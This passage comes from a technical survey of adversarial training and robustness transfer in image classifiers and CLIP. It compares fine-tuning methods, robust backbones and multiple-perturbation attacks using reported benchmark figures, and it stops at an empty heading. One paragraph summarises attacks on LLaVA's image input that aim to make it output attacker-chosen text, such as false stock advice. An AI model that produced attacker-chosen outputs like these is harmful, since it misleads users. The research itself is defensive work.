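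Hua and colleagues then asked how much each stage contributes. They used two transformers, ViT and Swin, with either ordinary or adversarial pre-training on ImageNet. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probing, adapters, LoRA, bias-only tuning and visual prompt tuning, which adds a few trainable vectors to the input of each layer. For adversarial fine-tuning they used seven-step PGD at 8/255. The Swin transformer's accuracy under ten-step PGD on Caltech256 was:

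| Fine-tuning method | Ordinary backbone, adversarial fine-tuning | Robust backbone, ordinary fine-tuning | Robust backbone, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 34.77% | 0.16% | 49.13% |
| Adapters | 10.27% | 3.90% | 52.73% |
| LoRA | 0.28% | 1.49% | 50.25% |
| Bias-only tuning | 1.44% | 0.79% | 52.43% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 18.36% | 11.50% | 53.07% |
| Linear probing | 0.60% | 47.10% | 54.47% |

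With an ordinary backbone, every parameter-efficient method scored below 20%. LoRA and bias-only tuning also had clean accuracy below 2%, so they had failed to learn the task. The failure depends on the task, since LoRA reached 47.67% under PGD on CIFAR-10 from the same backbone. CLIP's larger pre-training dataset did not help either. With full adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256, an ordinary CLIP backbone reached 5.29% accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.91% for a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet.

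When linear probing is used on a robust backbone, most of the final model's robustness comes from the backbone, because linear probing does not change its features. Linear probing on unaltered images gave 47.10% robustness, and adversarial fine-tuning added only about seven points. Full fine-tuning on unaltered images left only 0.16%, so Hua and colleagues attribute more than 99% of the fully fine-tuned model's final robustness to adversarial fine-tuning.

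That calculation understates the robust backbone's contribution. The same adversarial fine-tuning reached 49.13% from a robust backbone and 34.77% from an ordinary one, a difference of 14 points. Starting from a robust backbone evidently helps full adversarial fine-tuning produce a robust model, even though ordinary fine-tuning would have erased the backbone's robustness.

Linear probing works only when the backbone's features suit the new task. On CIFAR-10, adversarial linear probing reached 37.30% accuracy under PGD, compared with 59.12% for full adversarial fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues found that a test that takes little compute can predict how well adversarial linear probing will do. The better ordinary linear probing did relative to ordinary full fine-tuning, the better adversarial linear probing did relative to full adversarial fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.896. This correlation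 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only five datasets and each trained model appears in several of the comparisons.

### Training the final layer first

Hua and colleagues' two-stage method, an adversarial version of LP-FT, raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.44 points compared with starting from a random final layer, averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods. Zhao and Bagchi showed that one-step attacks can greatly reduce the method's training time.

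The gains differed widely between methods. Full fine-tuning gained 7.73 points of clean accuracy and 6.21 points under PGD, while adapters, LoRA and bias-only tuning averaged gains of 2.6 and 1.2 points. Much of the improvement in full fine-tuning came from Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds, where accuracy under PGD rose from 24.79% to 45.57%. Linear probing alone reached 45.45% on that dataset with identical clean accuracy, so the second stage added almost nothing.

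A stronger attack also changes which method looks best on Stanford Dogs. With a random final layer at the start, the results were:

| Method | PGD at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 45.45% | 30.90% | 73.50% |
| Adapters | 42.24% | 36.30% | 68.50% |

Linear probing leads under PGD but falls behind adapters under AutoAttack at the same budget. Hua and colleagues suggest this is because the backbone was adversarially pre-trained at a budget of only 4/255. Linear probing inherits most of its robustness from that stage, so it is strong at 4/255 and weaker at 8/255. Developers who rely on inherited robustness should therefore check the pre-training budget.

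Two earlier methods also try to preserve a robust backbone's properties during full fine-tuning:

- TWINS, which Liu, Xu and colleagues published in 2023, uses two networks with shared weights to keep separate statistics for the pre-training data and the new data.
- AutoLoRA, by Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, learns from unaltered images through a LoRA branch and from attacked images through the backbone itself, because the two kinds of image can pull the weights in opposite directions.

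Over Hua and colleagues' five datasets, average accuracy under PGD was 36.41% for TWINS, 39.32% for AutoLoRA and 46.25% for full fine-tuning with the two-stage method. But the two older methods used a ResNet-50, while the two-stage method used a Swin transformer, which scored 40.04% even with a random final layer. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the lead comes from the training method.

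### Starting from an ordinary backbone

The TWINS paper describes robust pre-training as indispensable, but most public backbones have had only ordinary training. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that part of the problem with making these backbones robust during fine-tuning is that attacks from the start delay learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task starts to rise almost immediately. With attacks of 4/255 from the start, the Swin transformer took about 10 passes through the data to begin learning Caltech256, 25 for a dataset of car models and more than 30 for one of aircraft variants. Training lasted only 50 passes, which left little time to learn the harder tasks.

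To fix this, the researchers raise the perturbation budget gradually. The model trains on unaltered images for the first 12 passes, the budget then rises linearly until pass 37, and the last 13 passes use the full budget. For a final budget of 4/255, the budget at pass 17 is 0.8/255. The gradual rise is essential. When the researchers switched directly from no attack to the full budget after 12 passes, clean accuracy on the car dataset ended at 1.90%.

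On the aircraft dataset, the schedule raised the Swin transformer's clean accuracy from 7.70% to 73.80% and its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 4.80% to 32.00%. Robust accuracy was nearly the same under AutoAttack, at 31.40%. This is the most favourable example, partly because Ngnawé and colleagues used the same backbone and dataset to choose when to raise the budget.

Where the fixed budget already worked, the schedule sometimes raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. On Stanford Dogs, Swin's clean accuracy rose from 61.89% to 72.70%, but its robust accuracy fell from 26.89% to 24.32%. Across six backbones and five datasets at 4/255, clean accuracy rose in all 30 cases and robust accuracy fell in nine.

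Ngnawé and colleagues prefer a measure they call expected robustness, which averages accuracy over every budget from zero to the maximum. The schedule improved this average in all 30 cases. The measure is useful if attacks vary in size, but an attacker who can use the whole budget has no reason to choose a smaller change. Against such an attacker, the drop on Stanford Dogs still matters.

A comparison of ConvNeXt backbones, which are convolutional networks, shows how far the schedule can make up for ordinary pre-training. Clean accuracy comes first and robust accuracy at 4/255 second:

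| Backbone and budget | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.60%, 4.50% | 83.27%, 61.54% | 69.60%, 43.20% |
| Ordinary, gradual | 78.40%, 38.00% | 89.41%, 61.45% | 88.90%, 57.70% |
| CLIP, fixed | 3.10%, 2.50% | 61.76%, 42.13% | 2.80%, 1.60% |
| CLIP, gradual | 81.70%, 50.70% | 81.19%, 52.68% | 90.90%, 74.10% |
| Robust, fixed | 78.30%, 62.00% | 85.20%, 67.11% | 86.10%, 68.40% |

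The robust backbone gives the highest robust accuracy on aircraft, by 11 points, and on Caltech256, by almost 6. On cars, the CLIP backbone with a gradual budget has almost 6 points more robust accuracy than the robust backbone, and higher clean accuracy too. CLIP was pre-trained on far more images, which may have given it better features for telling car models apart. The result on cars contradicts the claim that adversarial pre-training is indispensable. Hua and colleagues' poor results with CLIP may also have come partly from using the full budget throughout.

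### When adversarial pre-training pays off

Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. They combined 40 backbones with two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES, and adapted each combination to six small datasets in three ways. They measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur, and under AutoAttack with three kinds of perturbation budget, and combined all these measures in their ranking.

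The value of a robust backbone depended on how much fine-tuning followed. Robust backbones took the top three places with only five passes of full fine-tuning, and again in linear probing. With 50 passes, the best robust backbone came ninth out of 80 combinations, and an ordinary ConvNeXt came first. It had been pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned with TRADES.

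Long fine-tuning also gave much higher accuracy. Its best combination averaged 66% across all datasets and tests, compared with about 41% for the best after five passes and 43% for the best with linear probing. A robust backbone is therefore the best choice for short fine-tuning or linear probing, but it doesn't make either as accurate as long fine-tuning.

These rankings don't show which backbone resists attacks best. A model can rank highly because of its accuracy on clean or blurred images, and only five of the 40 backbones had adversarial pre-training, all on the smaller ImageNet. The winner's advantage may come from its larger pre-training dataset. Ngnawé and colleagues report robust accuracy separately, and in their experiments robust backbones usually still had clearly higher robust accuracy.

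Heuillet and colleagues used a fixed perturbation limit of 4/255, yet their best ordinary backbones learned every task, including aircraft variants. Training with TRADES may explain part of this, because its loss includes unaltered images from the start. Heuillet and colleagues also tuned the learning rates of the backbone and the final layer separately, which could have helped the models start learning sooner.

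The studies suggest that adversarial pre-training is unnecessary for a developer who has a strong ordinary backbone and can run long, full adversarial fine-tuning. It is much harder to do without when the developer can train only the final layer or a few added weights, or can fine-tune only briefly.

### Updating a small share of the weights

A newer method, SAFT, weakens even that case for adversarial pre-training. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start from an ordinary backbone and update only about 5% of its weights. To choose them, they run one pass of adversarial training and add up the size of each weight's gradient. They then freeze all but the 5% with the largest totals and fine-tune those adversarially.

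On a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet, the results were as follows, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 second:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial fine-tuning | 85.04%, 41.16% | 64.14%, 22.58% | 58.82%, 14.92% |
| LoRA | 79.51%, 38.63% | 60.78%, 19.76% | 55.53%, 4.89% |
| SAFT | 82.55%, 41.61% | 62.60%, 21.80% | 54.40%, 14.34% |

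SAFT nearly matches full fine-tuning in robustness but loses 1.5 to 4.4 points of clean accuracy. Its robustness depends heavily on which weights are updated. On CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, updating a random 5% of weights gave 11.92% accuracy, choosing weights by their gradients on unaltered images gave 25.36%, and SAFT gave 44.41%.

Wang, Ding and Wang call the selected weights "robustness-critical". In a fully fine-tuned model, setting the top 5% to zero cut accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights matter for ordinary classification too. When the researchers recomputed the set after ten passes of training, only 56% of the original weights were still in it.

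They suggest that LoRA fails on Tiny-ImageNet because the new task is far from the pre-training data. That is doubtful, since Tiny-ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs. All three of SAFT's main tests use small images of varied objects, so it is unclear whether SAFT would work on datasets such as aircraft variants, where ordinary backbones had the most trouble.

SAFT used less memory than full fine-tuning, peaking at 5.58 gibibytes compared with 6.55, but it took the same time because each step still computes the full gradient. LoRA took about 46% longer.

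### Hardening CLIP

CLIP is a harder test because it can perform a new task without any training images for that task, by matching each picture to the closest phrase. A robust version has to resist attacks on classes absent from its adversarial training.

Two widely used methods start with the ordinary CLIP model and briefly fine-tune its image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, trains the encoder to match each attacked picture to the phrase for its class. FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels and instead trains the encoder to keep the features of each attacked picture close to the original encoder's features for the unaltered picture. This is much like Shafahi and colleagues' penalty, but with attacked images.

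Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead used adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pre-training. Their model, ΔCLIP, learned from DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion images from the web with captions. The attacks altered the images so that they matched the wrong captions. The table gives clean accuracy first and accuracy under attack at 4/255 second, with no fine-tuning on any of the four tasks except ImageNet for TeCoA and FARE:

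| Model | ImageNet | Cars | CIFAR-10 | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6%, 0% | 79.4%, 0% | 94.9%, 0% | 61.4%, 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9%, 42.5% | 37.8%, 8.5% | 78.4%, 29.7% | 22.5%, 6.5% |
| FARE | 70.8%, 35.4% | 63.8%, 12.7% | 76.3%, 27.2% | 18.2%, 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8%, 60.0% | 91.7%, 88.0% | 95.1%, 68.0% | 37.8%, 5.0% |

TeCoA and FARE do reasonably well on ImageNet, the dataset used to make them robust, but lose much of their clean accuracy and robustness on other datasets. The ΔCLIP paper attributes this to overfitting. ΔCLIP stays close to ordinary CLIP or surpasses it on three of the four tasks, and its robustness carries over to cars and CIFAR-10. On satellite images it loses more than 23 points of clean accuracy and has almost no robustness, so even very broad adversarial pre-training doesn't work for every new task.

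ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the other adversarially trained models in the comparison, takes larger images, and was trained on different data with extra machine-written captions. Part of its lead on cars probably comes from the data, since an ordinary CLIP model trained on a different web collection from OpenAI's scored 89.6% on unaltered car images, about ten points above OpenAI's model.

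ΔCLIP's training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's machine-learning chips, and processed about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats. To limit computation, the researchers used small 112-by-112 images and only two attack steps for the first 5.1 billion, then larger images and up to four steps for the rest. Two attack steps raise the work per image from 3 units to 7, by the unit count used earlier. Few developers could afford this training, but one group can do it once and publish the weights for others.

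### Robust CLIP inside larger models

Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP as their image encoder, so a developer can make them more robust by replacing that part. LLaVA, for example, connects CLIP's encoder to a language model. Wang, Xie and colleagues built versions of LLaVA with different encoders and tested them on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs:

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered images | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
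|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

For the last row, the researchers also attacked the images while training LLaVA to answer questions. This added 11.3 points under the stronger attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.3 points. The same training with an ordinary CLIP encoder made the model collapse completely. As with Hua and colleagues' parameter-efficient methods, adversarial fine-tuning failed without a robust starting point, although the researchers didn't report trying a gradual budget.

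They also tested attacks that try to make LLaVA produce a particular sentence, such as false advice to sell stocks. At 4/255, the attacks always succeeded against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and never against the hardened versions. At 16/255, they succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with ΔCLIP and adversarial training of LLaVA. These rates come from only 60 attempts per model. TeCoA's rate is also less reassuring than it seems, because any output other than the attacker's sentence counted as a successful defence, and TeCoA's captions under attack often had little to do with the picture.

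Brief fine-tuning remains the affordable option for most developers, and researchers are still improving it. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present DAFT, which combines two training signals. The first keeps an attacked image's features close to the original encoder's features for the unaltered image, as FARE does. The second pulls the attacked image's features towards a full description of the image and away from the most similar description of another image in the batch. A description contains more than a class name, so the encoder can learn to protect details that a larger model needs for captions and answers. They changed only the image encoder and report higher robustness than earlier fine-tuning methods on classification, captioning and question answering.

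## Experiments on using robust models to gain ordinary accuracy on new tasks

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on its original task, but the backbone can be more accurate than an ordinary one on a new task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet in the ordinary way and another adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The ordinary network labelled 75.80% of ImageNet's test images correctly and the robust one 62.83%. They then froze both backbones and trained new final layers on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.61% with the ordinary backbone and 94.77% with the robust one.

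The result was surprising because Kornblith and colleagues had found in 2019 that backbones with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better on new tasks. These experiments involve no attacks after pre-training. The aim is higher clean accuracy, whether or not the new classifier inherits any robustness.

### Twelve new tasks

Salman and colleagues trained ResNets of four sizes with nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, as well as in the ordinary way. They adapted the backbones to 12 datasets, either by linear probing or by full fine-tuning. For each dataset they chose the best architecture and, for the robust backbones, the best budget. These are the average clean accuracies over ten runs:

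| Dataset | Linear probing, ordinary | Linear probing, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
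| Caltech-101 | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Birds (Birdsnap) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |

With linear probing, the robust backbones were on average 5.2 points more accurate than the ordinary ones, or 2.7 points without the two CIFAR datasets. Full fine-tuning cut the average lead to 0.75 points, because it can correct an ordinary backbone's features. Full fine-tuning was also far more accurate than linear probing on most datasets, so a developer who can fully fine-tune has little to gain from a robust backbone.

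Searching for the best budget takes extra compute. Salman and colleagues trained with three attack steps, which takes 9 units of compute per image by the earlier count, compared with 3 for ordinary training. Training one architecture at all nine budgets therefore takes about 27 times as much compute as training one ordinary backbone. They published their backbones, so other developers only have to repeat the adaptation.

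### How strong were the ordinary backbones?

Some of these gains may come from weak results for the ordinary networks. With linear probing on CIFAR-100, the widest ordinary network scored 57.68%, and the same network trained with a budget of 0.01 scored 72.88%. Spread evenly over an image of ImageNet size, that budget moves each colour value by less than a hundredth of one brightness step. The same budget raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only about two points and slightly lowered that of a network twice as wide. Training against so weak an attack seems unlikely to improve the features enough to add 15 points, so the widest ordinary network may have been a poor one for transfer.

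Several of the leads in the table depend on this network. With ResNet-50 alone, the lead on food falls from 3.6 points to 0.5, and the lead on scenes falls from 2.8 to 0.1. Outside the CIFAR datasets, the robust ResNet-50s lead by about 1.4 points on average, even when the best budget is used for each dataset. The CIFAR gains remain large with every architecture.

The suspicious network also affects Salman and colleagues' conclusion about width. They found that widening an ordinary network eventually stops helping transfer or even harms it, while robust networks keep improving. On CIFAR-100, linear probing with ordinary networks of single, double and quadruple width gave 57.94%, 60.14% and 57.68%. Robust networks of the same widths, trained with a budget of 3, gave 79.43%, 80.61% and 81.08%. The ordinary networks' drop from double to quadruple width comes from the suspicious network.

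Shafahi and colleagues' earlier experiment raises a similar doubt about the CIFAR-10 result, because their frozen robust ResNet-50 did slightly *worse* on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary one. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, suggest that the results differ because Shafahi and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget. But Salman and colleagues also tested ℓ∞ budgets, and at 4/255 their frozen robust ResNet-50 reached 93.35%, compared with 78.16% for the ordinary one. The more obvious difference is that Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary backbone reached about 90%, more than ten points higher than Salman and colleagues', so the way each group trained the final layer may account for much of the gap.

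### Accuracy and robustness pull in opposite directions

Salman and colleagues proposed that ImageNet accuracy and robustness both help on a new task. Adversarial training increases robustness but lowers ImageNet accuracy, so its net effect depends on the perturbation budget. To test this, they fixed the budget at 3, trained six other architectures and fully fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among these robust networks, compared with 79% among ordinary networks. A more accurate robust backbone should therefore transfer better.

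It is harder to show that robustness helps when ImageNet accuracy is held fixed. A robust DenseNet-161 and an ordinary MobileNet-v2 had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, at 66.12% and 65.26%. After full fine-tuning, the robust network was more accurate by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on Caltech-256. But the two networks differ in architecture as well as robustness, and MobileNet is designed to be small. Compared with an ordinary DenseNet-161, the robust one was 0.8 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points less accurate on Caltech-256.

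### Budget and image resolution

The best budget varied widely between datasets. For linear probing with ResNet-50, it was 3 on both CIFAR datasets and 1 or less on all the others. On the flowers dataset, no robust ResNet-50 was more accurate than the ordinary one.

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose a single pixel determines the label, and its value differs by δ between two classes. Adversarial training with a budget larger than δ makes the backbone ignore that difference, so the new task becomes impossible.

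Developers enlarge CIFAR images to ImageNet's size, so the backbone receives images with coarser differences. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels across turns each pixel into a block of about 49 pixels. A change of δ to one original pixel therefore has an ℓ2 size of √49 × δ, or 7δ, in the enlarged image. An ℓ2 budget of 3 on the enlarged image corresponds to about 0.43 on the original.

To test the effect of resolution, the researchers shrank every dataset's images to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Linear probing with ResNet-50 gave these results:

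| Dataset | Original images, ordinary | Original images, budget of 3 | Shrunk images, ordinary | Shrunk images, budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 79.63% | 94.81% |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 87.43% | 56.55% | 78.86% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 36.46% | 46.45% |

The robust backbone was 8 points behind on the original pet photographs but 15 points ahead on the shrunk ones, which had the same animals and labels. This is the clearest evidence on when a robust backbone helps, and much of its advantage on CIFAR seems to come from working better on blurry, enlarged images. A developer with sharp photographs should expect a much smaller advantage.

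The single-pixel example explains why a large budget does less harm on enlarged images, but not why it helps. It may help because ordinary networks rely heavily on texture, which shrinking destroys, while robust networks rely more on shape. Utrera and colleagues tested this on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the shapes of objects but replaces their textures with those of paintings. Without adaptation, a robust ResNet-50 scored 20.1% and an ordinary one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on the stylized images, they scored 64.2% and 36.1%.

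Lower sensitivity to texture doesn't fully explain why adversarially trained models transfer better. Salman and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on Stylized ImageNet to make them less sensitive to texture, but adversarially trained backbones did better on every new task they compared.

### Small datasets

Utrera and colleagues studied how the gain depends on the amount of data for the new task. They fine-tuned the last three blocks of a ResNet-50 and a new final layer on random subsets of six datasets. Their robust backbone was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and had 57.90% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary one. This table gives the ordinary backbone's accuracy first, then the robust one's. KMNIST is a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters.

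| Dataset | 400 training images | 3,200 training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 37.30%, 61.97% | 74.31%, 85.55% | 95.33%, 96.02% |
| KMNIST | 52.45%, 71.65% | 81.42%, 89.68% | 98.07%, 98.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.84%, 71.65% | 83.77%, 87.56% | 95.36%, 95.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.57%, 21.74% | 51.46%, 56.91% | 78.49%, 79.24% |

The gains were largest on house numbers (SVHN) and Japanese characters (KMNIST), which look least like ImageNet's photographs. They nearly vanished with the full datasets, and a network trained from scratch on all of SVHN or KMNIST beat both backbones.

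All six datasets consist of small images that the researchers enlarged, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of low resolution. Salman and colleagues' results suggest that scarce data alone isn't enough to give robust backbones a clear advantage. Their flower, pet and texture datasets each have fewer than 4,000 training images, but at much higher resolution, and the robust backbones led by at most 0.22 points with linear probing. However, the lead was 2.5 points on Caltech-101, which has about as few training images.

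Utrera and colleagues also tested whether pre-training needs strong attacks. A backbone trained with one attack step transferred nearly as well as one trained with 20. By the unit count, using one step would cut the work per image from 43 units to 5. Training on random noise also helped, but less.

### The robust-features hypothesis

A common explanation for these gains starts from the idea that images contain two kinds of useful pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

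$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features because both lower the loss. According to the hypothesis, attacks work by changing the non-robust features, which people don't notice.

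The main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images:

1. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image and picked a new label, so that a picture of a dog might become a "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it the new label. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They trained a new classifier on the altered images with the new labels, which a person would consider wrong.
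4. They tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have scored no better than the 10% expected by chance. It scored 63.3% when the new labels were random. A small part of that could come from traces of robust features in the alterations, so the researchers also used a fixed rule that, for example, gave all dogs the same wrong label. Relying on robust features would then consistently give the wrong answer, but the classifier still scored 43.7%.

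They also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each image, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until its features in a robust network matched those of the original image. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with good clean accuracy and some robustness. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the classifier had almost no robustness.

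The hypothesis explains well why adversarial training lowers accuracy on the original task, since the model gives up features that help there. Explaining a gain on a new task also requires assuming that robust features are more likely to be useful in other datasets. Utrera and colleagues argue this and offer some indirect evidence. They fine-tuned both backbones on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images and estimated which training image had most influenced each prediction. That image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust model and 55.1% for the ordinary one.

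Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, support part of this assumption. They built robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet and trained models on them in several ways, some without labels. With ordinary supervised training, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the accuracy reached with the original images, and robust features gave 88.0%. With a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, the figures were 14.1% and 86.1%. Non-robust features seem to be shortcuts that suit one way of learning, though this experiment changed the training method and not the task.

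Li, Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on the "robust" images had little robustness under AutoAttack, which undermines Ilyas and colleagues' other experiment. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit flaws in a particular model's weights without using non-robust features, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

Another version of the explanation is that robust features apply to more tasks because they resemble the features people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, disputes that robustness implies human-like categorization. The resolution test also counts against the claim that robust features are better in general, because the robust ResNet-50 was less accurate than the ordinary one on sharp photographs of pets and food.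 Salman and colleagues treat the cause of the gains as an open problem.

### Other tasks and newer backbones

In smaller-scale experiments outside classification, Salman and colleagues used ResNet-50 backbones for object detection, which draws a box around each object, and instance segmentation, which traces each object's outline. The best robust backbone beat the matching ordinary one on all three benchmarks. However, on COCO, a standard detection dataset, an older version of the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust one. The older version suits the detection software's default settings better.

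Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, fully fine-tuned four of the published robust ResNet-50s on COCO and on ADE20K, where the model labels every pixel of a scene. Clean performance fell as the perturbation budget used in pre-training rose from 0.1 to 5. This fits the pattern in classification, where small budgets work best on sharp photographs, and it means a developer can't expect a gain from choosing the most robust backbone.

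There is much less evidence for vision transformers. Salman and colleagues and Utrera and colleagues used only convolutional networks with supervised pre-training, and Yamada and Otani left adversarially trained transformers to future work. Hua and colleagues compared robust and ordinary transformers, but they tabulate clean accuracy only after adversarial fine-tuning, which itself changes clean accuracy. None of these studies tests whether adversarial pre-training makes a self-supervised backbone, which learns from images without labels, better at new tasks.

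The comparison of ΔCLIP, the adversarially pre-trained model described earlier, with ordinary CLIP comes closest to testing a robust model against a strong modern backbone. ΔCLIP does better on cars but much worse on satellite images. Because the two models also differ in size and training data, these results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Newer robust backbones have lost less of their original accuracy. One adversarially trained Swin-L scores 79.7% on ImageNet, 17 points above Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 with a budget of 3, and by their account it should transfer better. But ordinary backbones have also improved, largely through pre-training on much broader data. With full fine-tuning, robust models usually led ordinary ResNets trained only on ImageNet by less than one point, and that lead doesn't show that robust models would outperform the newer ordinary backbones.

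## Tests on attacks and data the model was not trained for

An attacker may change images in ways the model wasn't trained to resist, and the images a model receives in use may differ from its training images. Researchers therefore test how robust adversarially trained models remain against new kinds of attack, on corrupted images, and on photographs from other sources.

### Changing the measure of an attack

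Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks can conflict with robustness to ℓ1 attacks, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. Tramèr and Boneh proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) for Tsipras and colleagues' task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can make all the weak features lean towards the wrong label but can't flip the strong one, so a model must rely on the strong feature to resist the attack. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip that feature, though it can't also reverse the weak ones.

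The ℓ∞ attack makes inputs labelled +1 look exactly like inputs labelled −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both cases the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. A classifier that gets the first group right therefore gets the second group wrong. Its average error over the two attacks is at least one half, no better than always giving the same label.

Photographs show a milder conflict. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, against ℓ1 changes, or against small rotations and shifts of the whole image. They then let the attacker choose the more damaging of two types of attack for each image:

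| Attacks used in training | Accuracy, attacker chooses ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | Accuracy, attacker chooses ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both types | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks meant attacking each image in both ways and using the version with the higher loss. This gave the best protection against both, but it was still weaker than specialised training. Separate networks reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks. If training on both involved no trade-off, a single network could have reached 66.2% when the attacker could choose either type. The network trained on both scored about five points lower.

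Each added attack also takes more compute. In the units used earlier, a second seven-step attack raises the work per image from 17 to at least 31.

Training on two types of attack separately doesn't fully protect against a mixture of them. When the attacker could use part of the allowed change to rotate and shift an image and the rest for ℓ∞ changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together kept only about 50% accuracy, even on MNIST. Its first layer had learned to filter out pixel changes below a small threshold, which blocks ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can change a few pixels by more than the threshold, but gradient attacks such as PGD can't find those changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero. The network therefore looked robust during training, but attacks that don't use gradients broke it.

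### Unforeseen attacks

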